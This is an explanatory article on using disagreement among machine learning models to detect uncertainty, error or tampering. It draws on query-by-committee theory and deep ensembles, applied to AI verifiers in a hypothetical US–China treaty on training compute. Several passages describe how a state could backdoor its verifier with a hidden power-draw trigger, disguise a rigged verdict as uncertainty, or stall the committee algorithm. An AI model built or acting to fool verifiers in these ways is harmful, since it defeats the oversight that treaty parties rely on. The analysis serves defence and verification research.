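# Disagreement among machine learning models as a sign of uncertainty, error or tampering

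## Why models disagree and why it matters for verification

Two machine learning models built for the same task often give different answers about the same case. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used such disagreement to choose which examples a model should learn from next and to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong. More recently, they have used it to look for models that someone has tampered with. Researchers can detect disagreement without knowing the right answer, but disagreement alone does not show which answer is wrong or what caused the difference.

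International agreements on AI would run into this problem quickly, since rival states will want verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the United States and China could cooperate on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that the other is keeping to the rules, and considers having an AI system that both sides trust do some of the inspections. An AI system that judges whether a party has kept to an agreed rule is called a verifier.

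Suppose states A and B have agreed not to train large AI models in certain data centres, though they may still run finished models there to answer requests (called inference). Inspectors attach a meter to the power supply of some chips in state B, and both states receive the same recording. Each state runs the recording through a verifier it built itself. State A's verifier gives a probability of 0.95 that the chips were used for training, which would violate the agreement, while state B's gives 0.05.

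*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI computing by a chip's power draw. The test used 930 five-second recordings from a single NVIDIA H200, an AI chip.

### How two honest models come to differ

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, developers usually start with random weights and run it on examples whose answers they know, in this case power recordings labelled "training" or "inference". They measure the error in the model's outputs, adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat this many thousands of times. Very many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well. Which one the process reaches depends on the starting weights, the examples and their order, and the architecture,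 which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights.

Random starting weights alone can substantially affect a model's predictions. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Within each set, the models' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, with two exceptions in one set. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in a set for blood cells to 50% in a set for breast ultrasound.

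*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The models' predictions grew more alike early in training, then moved sharply apart. The predictions of larger models slowly came together again, faster as model size increased, but those of the smaller models never did.

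Verifiers from rival states would differ in much more than their random seeds. Each state would collect its own recordings and probably choose its own architecture, so some disagreement between the verifiers is normal even if every state is honest.

### What could explain the split verdict

State A's diplomats will suspect that state B has rigged its verifier. Several duller explanations fit the same two numbers.

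Models may disagree because the training data doesn't determine the answer. If each state had only a few hundred labelled recordings, and few of them resemble the work these chips were doing, then chance differences in training decide how each model classifies the case. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*, and more data or a better model would remove it.

The recording may be unfamiliar to one verifier or to both. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Verification is very vulnerable to it because states do not share recordings of their data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had no real measurements and tested its detector on simulated ones. For a verifier developed that way, the first real data centre would be unfamiliar. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying chip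 activity from power draw would be difficult against a determined state. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code, partly because this would provide correctly labelled data of the right kind. State B could also make a recording unfamiliar on purpose. In the H200 experiments, the researchers disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector hardened against disguises other than the one being tested still caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the four.

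The rule may be ambiguous. For example, if the chips were fine-tuning a finished model, that is, training it a little further on a small set of new examples, it may be unclear whether that counts as training a large model. Scher and Thiergart base their example rule on the total computation in pre-training, the main first stage, and add that later agreements may have to cover other stages too. Two competent lawyers or verifiers could disagree about the fine-tuning case in good faith. Such ambiguity is one source of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the question or the world itself and which more data of the same kind would not remove. Chance is another source. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has learned this perfectly will always predict heads, will be wrong on 45% of tosses,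 and will gain nothing from watching more of them.

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on what one can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin flip becomes more predictable to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, inspectors who cannot tell two activities apart from a power recording might be able to once they also measure network traffic.

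One of the verifiers may be a poor model, which can be hard to notice. The two inferior models that Lockfisch and colleagues found did not have the lowest scores in their set and would probably have passed as normal without a formal test. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty training runs of small language models, also contains a few outliers among runs that otherwise behaved very consistently.

State B's verifier may be a *planted dissenter*, built or altered to disagree when that suits state B. Any recording of obvious training would expose a crude version that always cleared state B. A subtler version would use a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its maker chose. State B might add a faint ripple to the power draw of its own data centres and train the verifier to return "inference" whenever the ripple is present. On all other recordings, the verifier would work normally.

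Somebody may also have altered the program while it ran, after inspectors had checked the stored file. Inspectors can test for this by running an approved copy on the same recording and comparing the outputs, but differences in arithmetic can change the outputs even when nobody has tampered with the program. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured this effect in a different field, audits of whether automated decisions treat groups fairly. They held the model, the records and the decision threshold fixed and varied the arithmetic, for instance how many digits the processor keeps in each multiplication. Under strict 32-bit arithmetic, a language model with 4 billion weights made the same 204,204 decisions on three different processors as it did in a more precise reference run. A common faster setting flipped 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and the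 two sets of people only partly overlapped. Heavier compression had a larger effect. A 24-billion-weight model in an 8-bit format, which can round the weights as well as the arithmetic, selected 54% of people where its reference selected 45%, and passed one fairness test that the reference had failed.

Zhang and Chu also give the condition for a flip. If *s* is the score under the reference arithmetic, *t* the threshold and *δ* the error that the other arithmetic adds, the decision can change only if |*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|. If an approved copy returned 0.95 where state B's machine had returned 0.05, mild differences in arithmetic would probably not explain the gap. If the copy were heavily compressed, one would want to measure *δ* before drawing that conclusion.

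### Counting disagreement

The *disagreement rate* of two models is the share of cases on which they give different answers. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers. When two verifiers differ on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two verifiers that are each 97% accurate could therefore differ on as many as 60 recordings in 1,000 even if nobody cheated. They could also differ on none, if they make the same errors on the same recordings.

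For more than two models the usual count is *vote entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread: zero if everything falls on one answer, at its highest if all answers are equally common. Let *k* be the number of models in the committee, *C* the number of possible answers and *V(c)* the number of models that vote for answer *c*. The normalised form in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* is

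D = −(1 / log min(k, C)) × Σ_c (V(c)/k) × log (V(c)/k)

With five verifiers and two possible answers, vote entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a four-to-one vote and 0.97 for a three-to-two vote. With two verifiers it can only be 0 or 1, and the dispute between A and B scores 1. Two verifiers that gave the same answer probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would also score 1, because the votes don't record how sure each model was.

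### Splitting the uncertainty

A finer measure keeps the probabilities. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p). Its unit is the bit. A prediction of 0.5 carries 1 bit of uncertainty, one of 0.95 about 0.29 bit, and a certain prediction none. For a committee of models, the following identity holds:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

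The mutual information is the part of an ensemble's uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its members. It measures how much one would learn about the answer from knowing which member produced the prediction. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used it to choose training examples. The method favors cases where the average prediction is uncertain because the individual models are confident in different answers.

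| Verifier A | Verifier B | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the two (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In the first three rows the averaged prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so an inspector who saw only the average could not tell the rows apart. When both verifiers return 0.5, none of that uncertainty comes from disagreement, because each verifier is undecided by itself. When one returns 0.95 and the other 0.05, about 0.71 bit comes from disagreement. At 0.60 and 0.40 the verdicts are still opposed and the vote entropy is still 1, but the mutual information, which is the part of the uncertainty due to disagreement, is almost zero. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification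 for trustworthy deep learning*, list this low value for different but hesitant views among the measure's known weaknesses. The last row is the dangerous one if both verifiers are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, likewise note that pooled entropy can stay low when a panel of AI judges confidently shares a mistake, and that such correlated errors are common enough to matter.

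Researchers usually treat the average entropy of an ensemble's members as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. There is some evidence that epistemic uncertainty can help find errors that aleatoric uncertainty misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, among the 5% of language model answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

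This reading is less reliable as a diagnosis of causes. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that the two quantities are appropriate measures. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats them as estimates of the uncertainty that would remain and the uncertainty that would disappear with unlimited further data, and shows that these estimates can be highly inaccurate. Both quantities are computed only from the models' outputs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that they do reflect the world if the models meet a demanding form of calibration. Ordinary *calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so of all the recordings to which a verifier assigns a 0.95 probability of being training, about 95% should turn out to be training.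 Developers can adjust a model to achieve this on familiar data, but Gillis and Trappenberg observe that the adjustment degrades under distribution shift.

The formula can mislead when a rule is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that language models facing an underspecified question can settle on one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. If state A's verifier treats fine-tuning as training and state B's does not, they may well output 0.95 and 0.05 rather than 0.5 each. The formula then counts 0.71 bit as lack of knowledge, although more recordings of the same kind would never settle what the treaty means.

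### The assumption of sincerity

Houlsby and colleagues derive the split for models drawn at random from the posterior distribution, which assigns each possible model a probability given the training data. Under that assumption, conflicting answers mean that the data are still consistent with conflicting models. In practice a committee only approximates such a draw, and two states' verifiers approximate it loosely because they have separate data and designs. The approximation requires at least that each member was trained in good faith to fit the evidence.

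When a model is planted to disagree, its maker chooses its answer, so the answer carries no information about what the data allow. The formula still returns 0.71 bit of disagreement for predictions of 0.95 and 0.05. State B can also disguise the dispute. If its verifier returns 0.5 instead of 0.05, the averaged prediction becomes 0.725 and the total uncertainty 0.85 bit, of which only 0.21 comes from disagreement. Most of the uncertainty then appears to lie in the recording itself, and state B's verifier looks merely unsure.

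## Query by committee: disagreement over what the data leave open

In the treaty example, a meter can record all day, but to label the recordings correctly, inspectors have to visit the data centre or read its code to learn what the chips were doing. Many machine learning problems similarly have plentiful data but few labels. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models on the same labelled data and requesting a new label only where they disagree. No model in the committee is built to mislead, so the models can disagree only about what the labelled data leave open.

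### The algorithm

The developer first chooses a class of possible rules, such as all rules that call a recording "training" if some reading exceeds a threshold. The *version space* is the set of those rules that give the right answer on every labelled case. It starts as the whole class, and each new label removes the rules that get that case wrong.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two, which works as follows:

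1. Take the next unlabelled case from the stream.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space. The draw follows the prior, which gives each rule a probability before any data arrive, restricted to the rules that survive.
3. If the two rules agree on the case, skip it and return to step 1.
4. If they differ, pay for the label, remove every rule that got the case wrong and return to step 1.

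Suppose a case splits the version space, with a fraction *F* of the rules (weighted by the prior) on one side and 1 − *F* on the other. Two random members then disagree with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*), and the label gives H(*F*) bits of information on average, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. Both quantities peak at *F* = 1/2, so the ideal query would cut the version space in half and yield one bit. For most models, though, nobody can compute the volumes of the two parts. Each trained model is only a single point in the version space, so Seung and colleagues use disagreement between a few such points as a substitute for knowing the space's shape. Larger committees that split evenly come closer to exact halving, but Freund and colleagues found only a minor improvement over two members.

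### The high-low game

In the simplest case, each recording has a single reading between 0 and 1. Recordings with readings above an unknown threshold *w* are training, and those below it are inference. The threshold and the readings are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. After some recordings have been labelled, the version space is the interval between the highest reading labelled "inference" and the lowest labelled "training", and its length is *V*.

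A case outside the interval causes no dispute, because all surviving thresholds agree about it. A case at fraction *u* of the way along the interval causes one if one member's threshold lies below it and the other's above it, which has probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). Averaged over the interval this is 1/3, so the chosen queries have the density 6*u*(1 − *u*), concentrated around the middle. The expected information of a chosen query, in natural units (nats), is therefore

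I = ∫₀¹ 6u(1−u) × [−u ln u − (1−u) ln(1−u)] du

The two terms in the square brackets contribute equally by symmetry, which leaves

I = 12 ∫₀¹ (u² − u³)(−ln u) du = 12 × (1/9 − 1/16) = 7/12 nat

One nat is about 1.44 bits, so each query yields about 0.84 bit. The same figure appears in an earlier paper by Freund, Seung and colleagues, *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. The figure doesn't depend on *V*, so the hundredth query yields as much information as the first.

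Random labels quickly become less informative. A random case falls inside the interval with probability *V*, and its label then provides half a nat on average, so the expected information is *V*/2 nat. Once the interval has shrunk to 0.01, a random label provides 0.005 nat on average.

The error of a rule drawn from the version space is the chance that it differs from the true threshold on a new case, which comes to *V*/3. A chosen query leaves 60% of the interval on average, and from this one can work out the average error after a given number of labels:

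| Labels | Random cases | Committee of two | Exact halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

Two members disagree on a random case with probability *V*/3, so at *V* = 0.01 the algorithm screens about 300 recordings for each one it sends for labelling. This is worthwhile if recordings are nearly free, but Seung and colleagues still counted it as a practical drawback, because the number screened per query grows in inverse proportion to the error.

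### Why the error falls exponentially

In the high-low game, the disagreement rate of two members and the error rate of one member are both *V*/3. The two rates are equal whenever the truth was drawn from the same prior as the members, because the truth is then, given the labels, one more random draw from the version space. Under this condition, disagreement can be used to estimate error without the correct answers, which measuring error usually requires.

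Freund and colleagues built their 1997 theorem on it. The theorem requires that

- some rule in the class fits every case, and labels carry no noise;
- the truth comes from the prior that the algorithm uses;
- the class has a finite VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way (1 for a single threshold);
- each query yields more than some fixed *g* > 0 bits in expectation, whatever the earlier queries and answers were.

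Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches an error below ε using a number of labels that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. The number of cases it processes grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for a learner that requests every label.

The proof limits the number of queries, *n*, among *m* random cases. The labels of all *m* cases together almost certainly contain at most (*d* + 1) log₂(*em*/*d*) bits of information, where *e* is about 2.718. The labels of the *n* queried cases provide at least about *gn*/2 of those bits. So *n* can grow only logarithmically with *m*, and the gaps between queries must grow exponentially. As the gaps grow, the committee disagrees less often, and by the identity above, its error must then be small.

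The theorem predicts the rate much better than the number of labels. For the high-low game with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its formula allows up to about 490 labels. By the average calculation behind the table, about seven are enough, and even random labelling needs only about 65.

The condition that every query yields at least *g* bits is the hard one to check. Seung and colleagues studied a perceptron, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign. They found, using simulations and an approximate method from statistical physics, that the information per query settles at a positive constant and the error falls exponentially. With random cases, the error falls more slowly, following a power law. The two error curves were almost identical when there were few labels per weight.

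The 1997 paper proves the perceptron result for priors and inputs close to uniform, after an initial phase in which the learner has every case labeled to find the approximate direction of the weights. The guaranteed information per query contains the factor α^(5d), where *d* is here the number of weights and α measures how narrow the search has become (1 would be a single direction). With ten weights and α = 0.9, the guarantee is under 0.004 bit. Actual queries may well provide far more information, but the proof doesn't show it. The 1992 analysis had claimed the exponential rate for a broader family that includes smooth neural networks, using an argument about very small version spaces. Freund and colleagues still listed the extension beyond perceptrons as an open question in 1997.

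A learner that invents its own cases can also gain a lot of information from each query and still not become accurate. Suppose two chip types have separate thresholds. A learner that always halves the interval for the first type gains a full bit each time, but its error never falls below a constant because it learns nothing about the second type. Query by committee avoids this by drawing its cases from the real stream. Freund and colleagues recall another problem with invented cases. When Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters that an algorithm had composed, many of the images contained no recognisable character.

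### Wrong labels and cases that no label can settle

One wrong label is enough to break the algorithm. Suppose the true threshold is 0.6 and the first disputed recording, with a reading of 0.5, is of inference, but the inspectors report training. The algorithm then removes every threshold above 0.5 from the version space, including the true one. The later labels are all correct, but they push the surviving thresholds up towards 0.5. The committee ends in near-perfect agreement but is wrong on the 10% of recordings between 0.5 and 0.6, so low disagreement no longer means low error. In a treaty, the inspected state might have arranged the wrong label. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, warn that a small amount of adversarial noise can make this kind of search behave badly.

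Noise near the boundary causes a different problem. Suppose that training and inference are equally common between 0.4 and 0.6, so the label of a recording there is a coin toss. The algorithm treats each label as certain. Eventually all the surviving thresholds lie in that zone, so the algorithm requests every further label there, and the committee converges on a random point. If the inspectors also hold labels for randomly chosen recordings, sooner or later a "training" label will fall below an "inference" label. No threshold fits both, so the version space is empty. Practical versions therefore keep the rules that fit most of the labels. These rules differ mainly over where to put the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm requests labels there. But all thresholds in that zone have the same true error, so more labels move the boundary without making it more accurate. Balcan and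 colleagues call most strategies for choosing labels *noise seeking* for this reason.

Balcan and colleagues' A² algorithm allows for noisy labels. It uses a sample of disputed cases to compute upper and lower bounds on each rule's error. It drops a rule only if its lower bound is above the lowest upper bound among all the rules, so a single mistake doesn't eliminate a rule. For threshold rules, it keeps the exponential reduction in labels, provided the noise is small compared with the target error.

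*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) limits the committee to models that perform well. *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the near-optimal decision trees and uses them as the committee, on the grounds that disagreement among models trained on perturbed data can reflect the perturbation more than real ambiguity.

Another remedy is to subtract the noise. *Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses questions by the mutual information from the previous section, which is the committee's total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of its members. When people label words, the subtraction discourages questions about neutral words such as "table", where the uncertainty comes mostly from the labellers. It only helps if the members return probabilities near 0.5 on such cases. Threshold rules that answer only yes or no have no uncertainty to subtract, so the formula would keep choosing recordings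 from the coin-toss zone.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the model decline to answer, with a guarantee that it does so only where the two possible labels are almost equally likely. This seems the most natural of the remedies for a treaty, because a verdict of "undetermined" would stop inspectors from repeatedly seeking an answer that the recordings don't contain.

Noise also limits how many labels any method can save. If the best rule in the class has an error rate η, the number of labels needed to come within ε of it grows at least like (η/ε)². With η = 5%, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies this minimum by 100. Even so, *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that for every class, choosing which examples to label makes the leading term in the number of labels smaller than for random labelling, by a factor proportional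 to η.

### When a member is not a fair draw

Freund and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the algorithm draws its members from the wrong prior, provided that prior gives every set of rules at least 1/λ of its true probability. The number of cases to screen then grows by a factor of about λ², while the number of labels grows only by a term proportional to log λ. This is reassuring for honest states that train their verifiers somewhat differently. The result doesn't cover a planted dissenter, because its maker picks a single rule and λ then has no finite value.

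The harm a planted member can do depends on whether it has to fit the known labels. Suppose it does, and in the high-low game it always puts its threshold at the top of the interval to clear as many recordings as possible. An honest member then disagrees with it at fraction *u* with probability *u*. By the same integral as before, a query still gives half a nat of information, or 0.72 bit, down from 0.84. The disagreement rate rises from *V*/3 to *V*/2, which overstates the honest member's error by half, but the labels still narrow the interval.

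This protection comes from the simplicity of the class. The usual measure of how far disagreement can spread is the *disagreement coefficient*. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines it using the share of cases on which at least two rules with an error of at most *r* disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this share to *r*, over all *r* above the target error ε. For thresholds it is 2, since rules with an error of at most *r* disagree only within a strip of width 2*r*. If rules may also contain an exception for any small group of recordings, every case has some pair of rules that disagree on it, and the coefficient is 1/ε. A backdoor is such an exception, and a verifier that contains one can fit every label the inspectors hold.

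A planted member that need not fit the labels can disagree about recordings whose answers are already certain, which wastes an inspection each time. It can also copy the honest member so that the two never disagree, which may be worse. The algorithm stops after a long enough run of agreements, and before any label has come in, the required length is (1/ε) ln(π²/3δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm would stop after 419 agreements and report an error below 1% without having obtained any labels.

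### Which disputes are worth an inspection

*How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) treats the choice of labels as a purchase. It trains each committee member on a resampled copy of the labelled data and uses the variance of their predictions to find cases where the data are thin. A treaty body with thousands of recordings and ten inspections a month could similarly rank disputed recordings by the information an inspection should yield per unit of cost. Mutual information would work better here than vote entropy, because it ranks a case where two members predict 0.95 and 0.05 well above one where they predict 0.60 and 0.40.

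The ranking assumes that a visit can settle the matter, but a dispute over whether fine-tuning counts as training has to be resolved by the people who wrote the rule.

It would be safer for each state to build its own committee, trained on data it trusts, and nominate half of the inspections. If they shared a committee made up of one verifier from each state, either state could create or suppress disputes at will. With separate committees, state B could waste its half of the inspections, but it could not stop state A from sending inspectors to check a recording on which state A's models disagree.

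Query by committee picks the inspections that would improve the verifiers most, but a treaty body has other reasons to inspect. If every verifier gives training a score of 0.95, a visit would do little to improve them, but it may be the most urgent. Recordings that all verifiers clear would never lead to a visit, so a state that knew how the verifiers decide could hide violations among them. Some inspections should therefore be random. If 1% of the cleared recordings hide a violation and inspectors check ten random ones a month, they have about a 10% chance of finding a violation in the first month and about 70% within a year.

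## Ensembles on unfamiliar data: disagreement as a warning

Query by committee draws its new cases from the same stream as the old ones, but data collected under a treaty may change. State B might install a new type of chip, and its recordings would then look unlike anything in the verifiers' training data. Operators would want a warning, because the verifiers' accuracy on familiar recordings would be a poor guide to their accuracy on the new ones. One possible warning is disagreement within an ensemble, which is another name for a committee of models.

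### Spread and error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied how the error of an ensemble depends on the disagreement among its members. For models that predict a number, with error measured as squared distance from the truth, the relation is exact:

error of the averaged prediction = average error of the members − spread of the members

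The spread is the members' average squared distance from their own mean. With *M* members f₁ … f_M, mean f̄ and truth *y*, the identity is

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The proof starts by splitting each member's error into (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and squaring it. Averaged over the members, the cross term 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

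Suppose three models estimate the power draw of a data centre at 90, 100 and 125 megawatts. Their mean is 105 and their spread is 216.7, whatever the true draw is:

| True draw (MW) | Average squared error of the members | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 241.7 | 216.7 | 25 |
| 200 | 9,241.7 | 216.7 | 9,025 |

Operators can compute the spread without knowing the truth, but not the members' average squared error. The spread is a lower limit on that error, because the average squared error equals the spread plus the squared error of the mean prediction, which cannot be negative. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong, but members that agree closely may all be wrong too.

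Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread "ambiguity", which could mislead a treaty lawyer because the term doesn't refer to ambiguity in the question. Models can disagree widely on a question with one clear answer and agree on one that the treaty leaves open.

The paper estimates the ensemble's error by combining the spread with cross-validation, which scores models on examples held back from their training. This works if the held-back examples resemble the new cases. After a shift they don't, so the members' error on the new cases is unknown again. Krogh and Vedelsby also generalise query by committee, requesting labels where the spread is largest.

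The identity also holds for classifiers with the Brier score as the error, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) gives this version, though its printed equation has the sign reversed. Suppose the verdict is split between 0.95 and 0.05, and the chips really were training. Counting only the probability of training, the members' squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.9025, which average 0.4525. Subtracting the spread of 0.2025 leaves 0.25, the error of the averaged verdict of 0.5.

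### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind turned this into a simple method for neural networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The developer trains several copies of one network, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. Older methods gave each member a resampled copy of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in the team's tests. Random starting weights and random order provided enough variety.

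On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network got 22.2% of the images wrong, five networks 19.1% and ten 18.7%. The team also trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it images of letters, for which it had no right answer. Ideally, it would spread the probability over all ten digits. As the team added networks, the averaged predictions on letters moved towards this ideal much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that takes less computation and gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it.

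The team's measure of disagreement adds up how far each member's probabilities lie from the ensemble's average. Divided by the number of members, it equals the mutual information from the split-verdict example. Disagreement was higher for letters that looked unlike any digit and lowest for "I", which looks like a 1. So disagreement depends on whether an input resembles the training examples in the features the networks use, and an input can do that without belonging to a known class.

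### Corruption and shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods on data that differed from the training set. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to two image collections. They also tested the methods on news texts about topics absent from the training data, and on advertising records in which they had randomly replaced some of the categories.

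Besides accuracy, they measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the image collections, ensembles were the most accurate under shift and the best calibrated when the shift was large. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but five networks were enough for most of the gain.

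Temperature scaling, the usual way to adjust a trained network's confidence on familiar data, worked well only under mild corruption. Its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption got stronger, and on shifted advertising data it gave worse Brier scores than no adjustment.

Another method beat ensembles on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook them on the advertising data once more than 60% of the categories had been scrambled. More importantly, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. A verifier that state A had calibrated on its own data centres could therefore be overconfident when used on state B's, and an ensemble would reduce this problem but not remove it.

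### Three tests from 2026

In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three copies of a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, then degraded 271 scans that none of the copies had trained on. Disagreement among the copies rose by about 31% under the strongest blur and by about 23% under the strongest bias field, a smooth distortion of brightness across the image. A single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5% under the same bias field, even though its calibration error rose by about 25%.

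As the scans degraded, overall disagreement rose, but it became slightly worse at locating the errors within a scan. Shet and colleagues measured this by the chance that a wrongly classified point gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. The scores were still a good guide to the errors, with this chance falling only from about 0.87 on clean scans to 0.86 on degraded ones. The rise in disagreement was also far out of proportion to the damage, since the overlap between the network's outlines and the experts' fell only from 0.900 to 0.882 under the worst bias field. The corruptions were synthetic, and the researchers capped their strength by eye, so a real change of scanner might behave differently.

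Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether disagreement still ranks cases by error far from the training data. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, here for a simulated running robot. Vakalis measured the rank correlation between error and the disagreement among five copies of one such model. This correlation is 1 if disagreement and error put the cases in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.678 for actions like those in the training data, but 0.027 for random actions (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), which made disagreement practically useless for ranking those cases. Moving either the starting situations or the actions alone away from the training data also weakened the correlation.

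The correlation did not collapse in two other families of world models, where it was 0.776 and 0.417 over a range of starting situations and actions. Adding a score for distance from the training data helped slightly in the weak family, but the same formula made the ranking worse in the other two. An operator would have to validate any such correction on the verifier that uses it.

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest of the three to reading a power meter. An ensemble classified faults in motor bearings from vibration snippets of about 20 milliseconds. It combined two different kinds of model built from decision trees with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The models were trained on motors running at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, then tested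 at 1,000. The ensemble was right 40.6% of the time, while always answering "normal" would have been right 50.0% of the time. Accuracy was even lower when either of the other speeds was held out for testing instead.

| Members that agreed with the ensemble's answer | Snippets | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,655 | 28.7% |
| Two | 3,203 | 72.9% |
| One | 976 | 66.9% |
| None | 25 | 64.0% |

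(None can agree because the averaged probabilities may favour an answer that no member ranks first.)

Disputed answers were wrong more than twice as often as unanimous ones, but about one error in seven had a unanimous vote. Checking every disputed snippet would have meant inspecting 72% of all snippets and still missing those errors. The snippets overlap and come from only four recordings, so the percentages from this one test may not be typical of a change in speed.

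### Why members agree far from the data

Consider two verifiers that read a single power level, which ran from 0 to 1 in their training data. Each returns the probability of training as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − w)))

with *w* = 0.45 for one and 0.55 for the other. At a reading of 0.5 they return 0.73 and 0.27, so the dispute is visible. Now state B installs a more powerful chip that reads 3 even when it only does inference. Both verifiers return a probability that is 1 for all practical purposes, and both are wrong. The two models differ about where the threshold lies but share the assumption that more power means training. Nothing in the data between 0 and 1 tested that assumption at 3, and the further out the reading is, the higher their confidence.

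Something similar seems to have happened when Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues fed their models signals from a different test rig. The entropy-based scores fell, so the models appeared more certain about completely foreign data. Disagreement between two logistic regressions was a better warning. One regression used statistics of the vibration over time and the other used its frequencies. They agreed on 52.6% of the snippets from familiar equipment and 2.9% of the foreign ones. The researchers describe this as a newer and less scrutinised part of their work, but it makes sense that models with different inputs would extrapolate differently.

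Models may also treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar, as the digit networks did with the letter "I". In Vakalis's weak family, the predicted futures drifted towards situations from the training data and away from what happened in the simulator. Vakalis doesn't claim that this caused the failure, but cites separate work by Berger and colleagues (2026) in which disagreement could fall while the physical error grew.

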